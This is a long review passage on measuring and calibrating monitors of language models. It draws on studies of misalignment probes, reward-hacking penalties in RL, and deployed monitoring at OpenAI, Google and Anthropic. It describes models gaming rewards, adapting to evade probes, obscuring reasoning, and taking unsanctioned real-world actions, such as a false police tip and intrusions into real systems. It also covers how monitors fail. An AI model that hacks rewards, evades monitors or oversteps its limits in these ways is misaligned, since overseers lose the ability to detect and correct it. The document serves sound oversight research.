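The monitors were random forests, one for each of four language models, fitted to runs on four datasets for which the true misalignment rate had also been measured. They were then tested on three new datasets, with alarms counted per checkpoint. Of 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, and the monitors missed 4 of them (1.8%). They flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor that used only the training loss, the usual measure of progress, missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints.

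"Dangerous" here means a misalignment rate above 6%, and the monitor flags a checkpoint when its predicted rate is above 6%. The 6% is therefore not a flag rate or a limit on false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues chose it on the calibration data by trying values from 1% to 20%, each time fitting the monitor on two random seeds and testing it on a third. They scored the results with a measure that weights precision more than power. A threshold of 5% scored slightly higher than 6% (93.6% versus 93.4%), but its miss rate was also higher (16.0% versus 8.4%), so they chose 6%. This is a sensible way to choose, although the two miss rates are not quite comparable because changing the threshold also changes which checkpoints count as dangerous.

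The labels near the threshold are also noisy. Each misalignment rate comes from at most 72 answers, so five bad answers are enough to label a checkpoint dangerous. A model with a true rate of 4% would give five or more bad answers about 16% of the time.

The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints of the same run are similar. Twelve of the runs stayed safe throughout, and the monitors flagged none of them. With only 12 independent runs, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 22% per run, at 95% confidence. All 12 also used the same dataset. The five false flags came from runs that became dangerous later, so a developer might find them useful.

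The monitor gives little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it first flagged four before the misalignment rate passed 6%, 16 at the checkpoint where the rate passed 6%, and four later. Developers can use it to choose which checkpoints to test properly.

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the monitor was simply detecting that the model had changed. They used a fourth dataset, about extreme sports, wrote a harmless answer to match each reckless one, and fine-tuned each model on both versions. In one model, harmless fine-tuning moved the activations 72% as far as reckless fine-tuning did, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitors had a false positive rate of 0.9% and missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints. So the seven measurements contain information about the kind of change, which a single score for total movement would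 lose.

### When the threshold stopped working

The monitor's low error rates depended on conditions staying close to those of calibration:

| Change after calibration | Misses with the old monitor | Misses after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | – |
| Reworded prompts for defining the traits | 8.8% | 4.6%, with a new threshold |
| Training all of the model's weights instead of a small added set | about 22% | Not tested |
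| A different and larger model, Qwen 14B | 100% | 16.4%, after refitting on that model |
| Starting from a model that is already misaligned | Failed to detect the misaligned runs | Refitting did not restore reliable detection |

Ranking held up much better than the threshold under some of these changes. AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984 after the rewording, and it was at least 0.92 when all the weights changed. Shire and Kim found the same pattern when they updated a finished model but kept the probe frozen. But the monitor transferred well to Phi-4, another larger model, and it worked on longer training runs once the calibration data included a long benign run and the monitor adjusted for the step number.

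The calibration data must also include enough dangerous checkpoints. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data from calibration, one model had three dangerous checkpoints left and two had none. The monitors for these three models missed every dangerous checkpoint in the test. The fourth model still had 65 dangerous examples from other datasets, and its monitor missed only 1.9% of the dangerous checkpoints in the test. Benign data alone is enough to set a limit on false alarms, but this monitor also needed examples of misalignment in its calibration data to predict misalignment.

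### Flags that change the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic check gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. One remedy is to subtract reward whenever a monitor flags an attempt.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments. A coding model could pass by overwriting the function that tests its code. A medical chatbot earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. A model writing short biographies earned extra reward for details, true or not. Wong and colleagues trained each set-up ten times with different random seeds.

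They used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe trained on related data from outside the environment, for example on deception in the coding case. The other was a language-model judge that scored each attempt from 0 to 10. The standard threshold was meant to give a false positive rate of 5% before training. For the coding probe, they calibrated this rate on the probe's own validation data, and it did not carry over to the coding environment:

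| Intended false positive rate | Actual rate on coding attempts | Power on coding attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

So a threshold with a nominal 5% rate was already off by a factor of two before training changed anything. When Wong and colleagues calibrated the judge on attempts from the environment itself, its actual rate was 3.5%, with 67% power. Judges also need to be calibrated separately. In *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), six language models scored finished transcripts for reward hacking, and at the same threshold of 50 out of 100, their false positive rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%.

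In the coding environment, most runs still ended in reward hacking under either monitor. Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. A passing attempt earned 3 points, code that ran earned another 0.5, and a flag cost 3. Write P for the monitor's power, F for its false positive rate and s for the share of honest attempts that pass. On average,

- a successful hack earns 3.5 − 3P,
- an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3F.

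Hacking therefore pays less than honesty only if

P − F > 1 − s.

Honest attempts passed about 35% of the time when hacking began to rise sharply, so the penalty would make hacking less rewarding than honest attempts only if the monitor's power exceeded its false positive rate by more than 65 percentage points. The probe's margin was 41 points at the 5% setting and 48 at the 10% setting, and the judge's was 64. All three fell short, so hacking would have remained more rewarding even if the model had never adapted to the monitor.

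However, the model did adapt. To separate the effect of adaptation from that of ordinary error, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so that the errors had no pattern for the model to learn. At 70% and 90% accuracy, the simulated monitors matched or beat real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, both in suppressing hacks and in how well the model learned to code. The 70% monitor is the more telling comparison because its margin is only 40 points, no better than the probe's and well below the judge's. Margin alone would not have favoured it, but it had no systematic weakness.

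Four judges had broadly similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less of it during training, so their initial test results were a poor guide to their later accuracy. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems at the end of training, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B, the standard judge.

A monitor kept out of training is not an independent check on the one used in training if both are judges of the same kind. Wong and colleagues tested this with three runs in which the standard judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%. On the same outputs, accuracy fell by 30% to 34% for three other judges that had played no part in those runs.

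### How many false alarms training can tolerate

Deployers usually want few false alarms, but in training a false alarm may mean discarding only one attempt out of many thousands. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend thresholds with high power, even if they produce many false alarms.

In the medical environment, the probe caught only 18% of hacks at a threshold with a false positive rate of about 10%. Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold until the probe caught 75% of hacks, but it then also flagged 48% of benign replies, a false positive rate too high for a deployed monitor. They dropped the flagged replies from training instead of penalising them, and they used easier questions. Hacking fell by 22 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of a model trained without the flaw in its reward. Performance fell by 1.2 points.

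The same approach did not work well in the biography environment. The probe version cut hacking by only 9 points there, while a similar set of improvements with a stronger judge cut it by 86. The probe had 68% power on its test data but only about 30% on the hacks that emerged during training. Wong and colleagues also tried making the penalty proportional to the probe's score and doubling its weight, but 40% of runs then collapsed into producing useless answers.

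Easier problems help partly because, as the inequality shows, the monitor needs a smaller margin when honest attempts succeed more often. This doesn't fully explain the effect. With no monitor, hacking always earns more reward than honest work, yet only 60% of runs on the easiest problems turned to hacking, compared with 100% on the hardest. A model has to discover a hack before training can reward it, and frequent honest success seems to make hacking less likely to take over.

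### A quiet monitor may mean very little

Once flags affect training, a falling flag rate could mean that the model is misbehaving less or that the monitor is catching a smaller share of the misbehavior.

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) produced both outcomes with the same settings. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write short programs, rewarded it for passing one visible test, and used two hidden tests to check whether each program worked. They measured hacking as the share of all outputs that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

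Two of Zhou and Tao's monitors estimate how early in its written reasoning the model settles on its final answer, since the common hack in this environment needed very little thought. One checks at five points in the reasoning and the other at one. A third monitor is a probe. All three passed the same test before training, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.78. They then trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed.

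| Monitor | Typical score at the end | Hacking share in the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point check | 0 in every run | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Single-point check | 0 in every run | 93%, 13%, 9% |
| Probe | About one billionth in every run | 95%, 97%, 96% |

With no monitor, the share was 98%. The typical scores for the first two monitors are medians, but the averages for the five-point check were just as uninformative, between 0.014 and 0.019 in all three runs. With averages that low, fewer than 4% of outputs can have scored 0.5 or more, so a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged almost no outputs whether the model was hacking 16% or 94% of the time. The single-point check was misleading because its average was lowest in the run with the most hacking.

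The probe failed because Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the program but read it at a later position during training, where its score was close to zero from the first recorded step. It was effectively switched off, so a dashboard would have shown no sign of a problem.

Zhou and Tao compared each attempt with seven others on the same problem and penalised it only if it scored above the group's average. Like fixed-fraction flagging, this method depends on relative scores and ignores their overall level. The average penalty was between 0.17 and 0.26 in all six runs with the first two monitors, so a developer who tracked it would have learned almost nothing about hacking. Zhou and Tao accept that this set-up makes a near-zero score easy to reach. Three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, and hacking might have increased with further training in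 the runs that had less of it. But even one pair of runs with the same reading and very different behaviour shows that developers can't use the reading to certify control.

One of Wong and colleagues' runs shows that a monitor can lose power even if the model never misbehaves. With a low threshold, the probe flagged about 60% of coding attempts at the start of training and almost none by the end. The model never hacked, so every flag was false. Wong and colleagues also tested the probe on saved hacks from other runs, and its power fell from 89% before this training to 48% after it. The model had adapted to the false alarms, and the probe would have missed more hacks if any had appeared later.

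A penalty on a model's written reasoning can mislead a developer in the same way. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Bowen Baker and colleagues, 2025), which Zhou and Tao cite, showed that such a penalty can suppress the visible evidence of misbehaviour faster than it reduces the misbehaviour itself. A developer who counted only the suspicious passages would overestimate the improvement.

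### What training records cannot settle

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) argue in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no analysis of training records alone can guarantee finding reward hacking, even though developers keep detailed records. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each answer.

Here, a hack is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The verifier can give the same verdicts in two cases, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training depends only on those verdicts, so the model goes through the same changes with the same probabilities, and the record of prompts, answers, rewards and gradients has the same distribution in both cases. Any alarm computed from the record must therefore go off equally often in both, so its power equals its false positive rate. The same two-point argument proves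 the blind-set theorem.

Knowing that hacks exist isn't enough for a monitor to identify them. The record is consistent with any given accepted answer being either correct or a hack, so any monitor will misclassify that answer at least half the time in one of the two cases. Moya and colleagues prove a similar limit on control. The record would look the same if the hacks were correct and the correct answers were hacks, so an adjustment that suppresses hacks in one case would suppress correct answers in the other.

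This result is compatible with the monitors in this section. A judge can recognise many hacks in the training record because it also uses knowledge of what programs and tests are for, which comes from outside the record. The proof treats every set of correct answers that fits the verifier's verdicts as possible, including one in which deleting a failing test is the right way to fix a program. People can immediately see that this is wrong, but they can't do the same for a subtle error in a long proof or an unfamiliar piece of code, so the theorem matters more in those cases.

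Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. This is less restrictive than it looks, because dropping the assumption would allow even more possible sets of correct answers, so detection from the record could only get harder. The more important restriction is that the monitor has no outside information. The result shows that a monitor needs such information, but not how much.

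Calibration can also go wrong if a developer treats every accepted answer as benign, because the benign reference set then includes the hacks. A 1% false-alarm limit would allow flags on only 1% of accepted answers. If 20% of accepted answers are hacks, even a monitor that ranks answers perfectly can catch only one hack in 20.

### What outside labels change

The missing information is whether an accepted answer is really correct, and Moya and colleagues call checking this an audit. If an audit of 299 randomly chosen accepted answers finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are hacks at that stage of training. This method needs no monitor and no assumption about scores, but it has to be repeated as the model changes.

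Audits can also correct the training itself. The probability p that the verifier accepts an answer is the probability of a correct answer plus that of a hack. Moya and colleagues use the audited errors to reduce the probability of a hack, but remove any part of the adjustment that would change how fast p grows. Since p then grows as it would have without the adjustment, any reduction in the probability of a hack must be matched by an equal increase in the probability of a correct answer.

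This was tested on a small language model that had to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts but only 2.2% were correct, so a single audit would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Auditing every accepted answer during training raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

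The theorem assumes that the audits cover every hack the model produces, so it does not guarantee the success with a quarter. This result is encouraging, but the hacks in this task were all similar, so a few examples were enough to show what to suppress. A model with many different hacks would probably need more audits, especially for the rare ones.

Expert audits are expensive, so it makes sense to use a monitor to select which answers need them. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) study such a system in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. In preference learning, a labeller chooses the better of two replies and the model learns to produce replies that labellers prefer. Because a plausible lie can fool a cheap labeller, the system uses a probe to score replies for deception and sends those above a threshold to an expensive labeller who more reliably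 prefers the truth.

This threshold limits misses instead of false alarms. At 90% power, a probe trained on the same dataset flagged 0.3% of honest replies from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. At the same power, probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest replies for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. For every 1,000 honest replies from Qwen, the experts would have to read at least 430 instead of 19. The mismatch between datasets made review more expensive but did not make the trained models more deceptive.

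A cheaper version of the system rejects flagged replies outright and uses no experts. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that it worked almost as well when false alarms were rare. It would be a bad idea with a mismatched probe, because training would penalize a large share of honest replies.

The probe scores replies only when labellers are comparing them, which gives the model less opportunity to adapt to it than a penalty during reinforcement learning would. Even so, the probe's power on the original replies is a poor guide to undetected deception in the finished model. With a threshold that caught 99% of deceptive replies in the dataset, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The improvement with size is encouraging, but both rates are far above the 1% that a developer might have expected.

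### Attempts and successes

Outside labels help only if they describe the behaviour that the developer wants to stop. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test but gain nothing because another test still fails. Someone has to decide whether misbehaviour includes such failed attempts or only deletions that leave every remaining test passing.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels 173,561 transcripts of Qwen3-8B solving programming problems for both attempted and successful shortcuts. The "attempt" label applies whenever the final files show a shortcut. The "success" label also requires that the program pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The 15,200 test-set transcripts in which the agent could edit the tests contain 2,478 attempts but only 333 successes.

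The choice of label changes every alarm statistic. Imagine a monitor that flags all 2,478 attempts and nothing else:

| | Judged by attempts | Judged by successes |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 2,478 | 333 |
| False flags | 0 | 2,145 |
| Precision | 100% | 13% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 14% |

The monitor and the model are the same across the columns. A threshold calibrated with success labels would also be too high to catch most attempts, because the "benign" reference set would contain 2,145 failed attempts. With a 5% limit on false positives, the monitor could flag at most 743 of the transcripts labeled benign under the success label, so even with perfect ranking it would catch no more than 43% of attempts.

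Training a monitor on the wrong label did more damage still. Jiang and colleagues trained several detectors on each label and tested them on both. They compared only transcripts of the same problem, so that a detector could not score well just by recognising which problems invite cheating. These are the AUROCs for a probe that reads activations after someone asks the model whether it responded truthfully:

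| Training label | Ranking attempts | Ranking successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 0.990 | 0.815 |
| Successes | 0.149 | 0.882 |

The detector trained on successes had an AUROC of 0.149, far worse than guessing, which means it gave attempted shortcuts lower scores than honest work about 85% of the time. About 97% of the attempts in its editable-test training data had failed and were therefore labeled benign, so the detector probably learned to associate signs of tampering with benign behavior. When the agent could not edit the tests, most attempts succeeded, so the labels for success and attempt mostly agreed and the performance gap was much smaller.

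For training, the attempt label is usually the better choice, since developers want to discourage failed shortcuts too. Wong and colleagues found evidence of this by accident. They used the true labels to remove every successful hack from training, as a perfect monitor for successes would, and hacking still took over in four of ten runs. Failed attempts and attempts accompanying correct solutions had stayed in the training data, so the model kept learning to attempt hacks.

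Jiang and colleagues also used attempt-trained monitors as penalties, with much better results than Wong and colleagues' first monitors. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions used shortcuts. Strong penalties reduced that share to 1% to 5%. Passing solutions without shortcuts made up 27% to 32% of all attempts, up from 5% to 8%, though not all of them were correct. The share of attempts that avoided shortcuts and also passed the hidden tests was 16% to 17%, up from 3% to 6%.

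Several differences could explain the better results. Jiang and colleagues trained their monitors on the same model and the same kind of task, and their prompts told the agent to make the tests pass by any means, which probably made the cheating blatant. They also used far larger penalties. A passing solution earned 1 point, and the penalty was a weight λ multiplied by a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A solution that cheated and passed therefore earned at least 1 − λ, while an honest failure with no suspicion earned 0. At λ = 0.5, cheating earned more than failing honestly even with a perfect monitor, and 81% of passing solutions cheated, almost the same as with no penalty. At λ = 10, fewer than 5% did.

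A penalty based on the wording of the code was less durable. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 during training, and cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions. A monitor that read activations and was held out of training still flagged 96% of the cheating solutions. Held-out monitors did worse in Wong and colleagues' test, where judges that had played no part in training were misled as well. Those judges all read the same text, whereas Jiang and colleagues' held-out monitor used different evidence from the penalty. This may explain the better result, and a developer who keeps a monitor in reserve should probably choose one that uses different evidence from the training penalty.

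## Observation of deployed monitors

In an experiment, researchers know which transcripts are bad because someone has labelled them. A company that monitors agents in daily use has only the alarms and its reviewers' opinions of them. Rearranging the formula for precision shows how far those can take it:

base rate = flag rate × precision / power.

A company can count a deployed monitor's flags and estimate precision by having people check them, but neither step measures power. Suppose the monitor flags 1 run in 10,000 and half of the flags are correct. The base rate is then 1 in 20,000 if power is 100%, and 1 in 200 if power is 1%.

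### OpenAI's coding agents

*How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, describes how the company monitors the coding agents its staff use. A language model reads what each agent saw, wrote and did, including its reasoning, and grades anything suspicious by severity. Over tens of millions of runs, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. It also flagged every case employees had reported independently.

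On these figures, the monitor's false positive rate for moderate alerts is at most about 1 in 10,000 benign runs, even if all those alerts were false. That rate is very low, but a monitor that flagged runs at random could match it.

The alert count doesn't measure precision, partly because many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. Like staged attacks mixed into live traffic, these tests would make precision look higher than it is on ordinary work. There were no alerts at the highest severity, so precision at that level is undefined.

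OpenAI did not say how many deliberate tests there were, so the tests can't be used to measure the monitor's power. An alert count includes only the tests that the monitor caught.

Employees found the reported cases without the monitor, but GovAI points out that catching all of them means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose that, of 1,000 bad runs, 100 are obvious and 900 are subtle, and employees report 30 of the obvious ones. A monitor that catches every obvious case and 5% of the subtle ones would catch all 30 reported cases, yet its power would be only 14.5%. The reported cases would be a fair test of power if employees were equally likely to notice every kind of misbehaviour, but that seems unlikely when an agent hides what it is doing.

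Anthropic's figures have a similar gap. Its August 2026 risk report describes a filter that leaves about 50 runs a week for researchers to read. That number reflects the agents' behaviour only if the filter's threshold is held constant, rather than adjusted to fit how much the researchers have time to read.

### What zero alarms can rule out

Suppose each run misbehaves with probability r, independently of the others, and the monitor catches misbehaviour with probability P. The chance that n runs produce no true alarm is

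(1 − rP)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nrP).

This stays above 5% as long as nrP is below about 3. Since nr is the number of bad runs to expect among the n, zero alarms limit that number, with 95% confidence, to about 3/P. For 10 million runs, this gives:

| Power | Bad runs to expect, upper limit | Upper limit per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 6 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 |
| 1% | 300 | 30 |

The middle column would be the same for 10,000 runs or 10 billion. More silent runs lower the limit on the rate of misbehaviour, but the limit on the expected number of bad runs depends only on power. (The limit on how many bad runs actually occurred is a little lower. At 50% power, five bad runs would all escape only 3% of the time.)

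Applying this to OpenAI's count of zero requires P to be the chance that the monitor gives a very serious act the highest grade. Sabotage that the monitor detects but grades as moderate counts as a miss here.

An average value for P can also mislead. A monitor with 50% power might catch every attempt to steal a password and no attempt to weaken a safety test. The absence of alarms would then rule out frequent password theft but place no limit on how often agents try to weaken safety tests. Similarly, detections may not be independent. If hundreds of copies of an agent share a flaw that the monitor can't recognise, it will miss all of them.

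Low detection rates need the same correction as zeros. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that offline monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (single model outputs) and clearly dishonest behaviour in under 0.0002%. These rates count only detected behaviour, so at 10% power the true rates could be ten times as high. Measuring per completion rather than per agent run also makes the rates look smaller. If a run has 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% of completions could affect up to 2% of runs.

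### Google's probes for Gemini

Power is easier to measure when the threat is a malicious user, because experts can write realistic attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read the activations of Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Their results shaped the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

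They set no cap on false alarms. Instead, they chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data, with a weight of 50 on the false positive rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the miss rate. Under this rule, it is worth lowering the threshold only if each extra percentage point of false alarms buys at least ten points of power. (The overall error rates in the paper's results fit a weight of 2 on misses better than the stated 5, which would raise the price to 25 points.)

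A ratio of ten implicitly assumes a base rate. It makes sense if 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack and missing one does about 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 1 prompt in 100,000 is an attack, the same threshold is right only if a miss does 10,000 times as much harm. A deployer who copies the ratio without knowing the base rate therefore doesn't know how much worse than a false alarm they have assumed a miss to be.

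Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data differ from the validation data. The ordinary prompts were unrelated to coding in the validation data but all about coding in the test data. The test also included conversations, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which was asked to classify the same prompts.

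| Test data | Type of error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | False alarms | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarms | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Misses | 3.0% | 6.1% |
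| Attacks spread over a conversation | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

This probe misses 2% of one kind of attack and 42% of another, so no single number can describe its power. Its false positive rate would also be perhaps ten times as high for people who work in computer security as for other users, which may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a closer look.

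Two other probes in the same test had false alarm rates of about 1% on short prompts, but their thresholds transferred badly to long ones. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, because the harmless text pulled the average down. A probe that added up the highest scores flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The two-stage design sets two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold go through, prompts above the upper one are flagged, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. When the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. One combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy, because the uncertainty ranges overlap a good deal and Kramár and colleagues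 used the test results to find the best share of prompts to send to Flash.

The larger model can correct only the probe's uncertain decisions. It never receives attacks that score below the lower threshold, so the system's power can't exceed the share of attacks above that threshold. The 8% figure is also specific to the test mix. With fixed thresholds, a change in live traffic could send far more prompts to the larger model, and a deployer should budget for that.

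These are all error rates on labelled test sets, so they don't measure how many people try to misuse Gemini or how often the deployed probes catch them.

### Misses that came to light later

On 18 July 2026, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was working on an automated test, with instructions to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

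Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour and three others. Claude models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a web tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

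The false tip is clear evidence that Anthropic's oversight as a whole missed something, though it doesn't show which part failed. The model's instructions banned purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms. A monitor that checked only for broken rules might have read the whole run and found nothing wrong. It may also be that no monitor examined the run in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had generally reviewed evaluations only afterwards, and only a sample of them.

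Searches of old records for missed incidents can also miss some. After a disclosure by OpenAI in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity exercises and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The search overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering files for an outside investigator.

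Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. The four were not a random sample of such incidents, since an earlier search had already found three of them and all four came from exercises built by the same partner. If they had been a random sample, catching all four would show, with 95% confidence, that the scan's power was at least 47%. An incident of a different kind could well have been harder to find.

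The incidents are more useful as test cases for monitors. Anthropic replayed three of them to see what its existing systems would have done:

| Model in the incident | Actions flagged by the offline monitor | Actions blocked by the auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 1% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 50% | 55% |
| An internal research model | Caught, but only because the model wrote about the harm | 7% |

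The offline monitor reads transcripts afterward, and the auto-mode classifier checks an agent's actions before they run. Anthropic concluded that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The monitor treated the actions as harmless because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%.

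Hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not work in every case. The monitor flagged nothing in the research model's actions, so it would have missed the incident without the reasoning. A deployer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and accept a flag from either version, but two monitors produce more false alarms than one, so the deployer would have to set the thresholds for the pair.

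False alarms also help explain why stronger monitors were absent. Anthropic doesn't use its cyberattack classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much. They would have stopped all three runs, but they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each, including many from before the model reached the internet. The exercise was to break into a computer, so they would have stopped harmless runs as well. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors reliably catch the three incidents, but it built them after the incidents, so this is a weak test of whether they would catch a new one.

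Sometimes a monitor raises no alarms because it is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but thought it more likely than before that similar problems existed elsewhere. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. A monitor with 90% power that covers only half of an agent's runs catches at most 45% of the misbehaviour, assuming bad runs are equally common in both halves. Reports of alarm counts should therefore include the number of runs the monitor checked.

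Even a small set of runs is informative when the total number is known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36% if the runs are independent. The test was a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary use.

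### Planted cases

A company can measure power by planting transcripts that it knows to be bad and counting how many the monitor catches. If 80 of 100 planted cases trigger a flag, power on cases like them is between about 71% and 87%, with 95% confidence. If the monitor catches all of 59 planted cases, power is at least 95%. Zero alarms in 10 million ordinary runs would then mean that at most about three runs of that kind are to be expected. (The confidence in this combined statement is only 90%, because either half of it could be wrong.)

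The planted cases have to pass through the whole system. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of them, a second filter keeps 60% of those flags, and reviewers recognise 80% of what they receive. The system's overall power is then 43%, but a company that tested only the first stage could report 90%. GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review and the share of model outputs monitored in each type of deployment. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publication to say that its staged attacks had tested one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system.

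Human reviewers need testing too. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. Such mistakes lower the system's power. They also make the monitor look less precise than it is, which may tempt a company to raise the threshold and miss even more.

Planted cases can't reveal the base rate, because the company decides how many to plant. They also can't measure power against misbehaviour that nobody thought of. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had never tested such an exercise before the summer of 2026. Replays of real incidents are more realistic than invented attacks, but there are few of them. The offline monitor caught two of three incidents, which is compatible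 with a power anywhere from 9% to 99%.

### Random audits

Someone has to read runs that the monitor did not flag to find misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. If the company picks these runs at random, the findings generalise to all unflagged runs, even if the runs depend on one another.

Misbehaviour is rare, so a random audit of unflagged runs can easily miss it. If 0.1% of unflagged runs were bad, a random sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. An audit of 3,000 that finds nothing therefore can't rule out that about 0.1% are bad, which is 10,000 runs in 10 million. If reviewers had confirmed 500 true flags in the same period, the monitor's power could be as low as 5%.

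To show that power is at least 50%, the company would have to show that the monitor missed no more than 500 runs, or 1 in 20,000 of those it left unflagged. That would require reading about 60,000 unflagged transcripts and finding no misses. At ten minutes each, this would take 10,000 hours, compared with 500 hours for the audit of 3,000.

The company can learn more from the same review hours by reading more of the runs that scored just below the threshold, provided it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose it reads 1,500 transcripts from the top 1% of unflagged scores and 1,500 from the rest, and all are clean. There could then be up to about 200 misses near the threshold, but still nearly 20,000 among the lower-scoring runs. This sampling is a good way to decide whether to lower the threshold, but it can't rule out misbehaviour that the monitor scores as ordinary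 work.

These limits assume that readers recognise misbehaviour. If they would notice only half of the bad runs, the limit from the clean audit of 3,000 runs rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. A company can measure how often readers notice bad runs by planting known cases in the audit sample. An audit also covers only the set of runs from which the company draws its sample. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because the transcript was not in the set it examined, so reading more of that set would not have found it.
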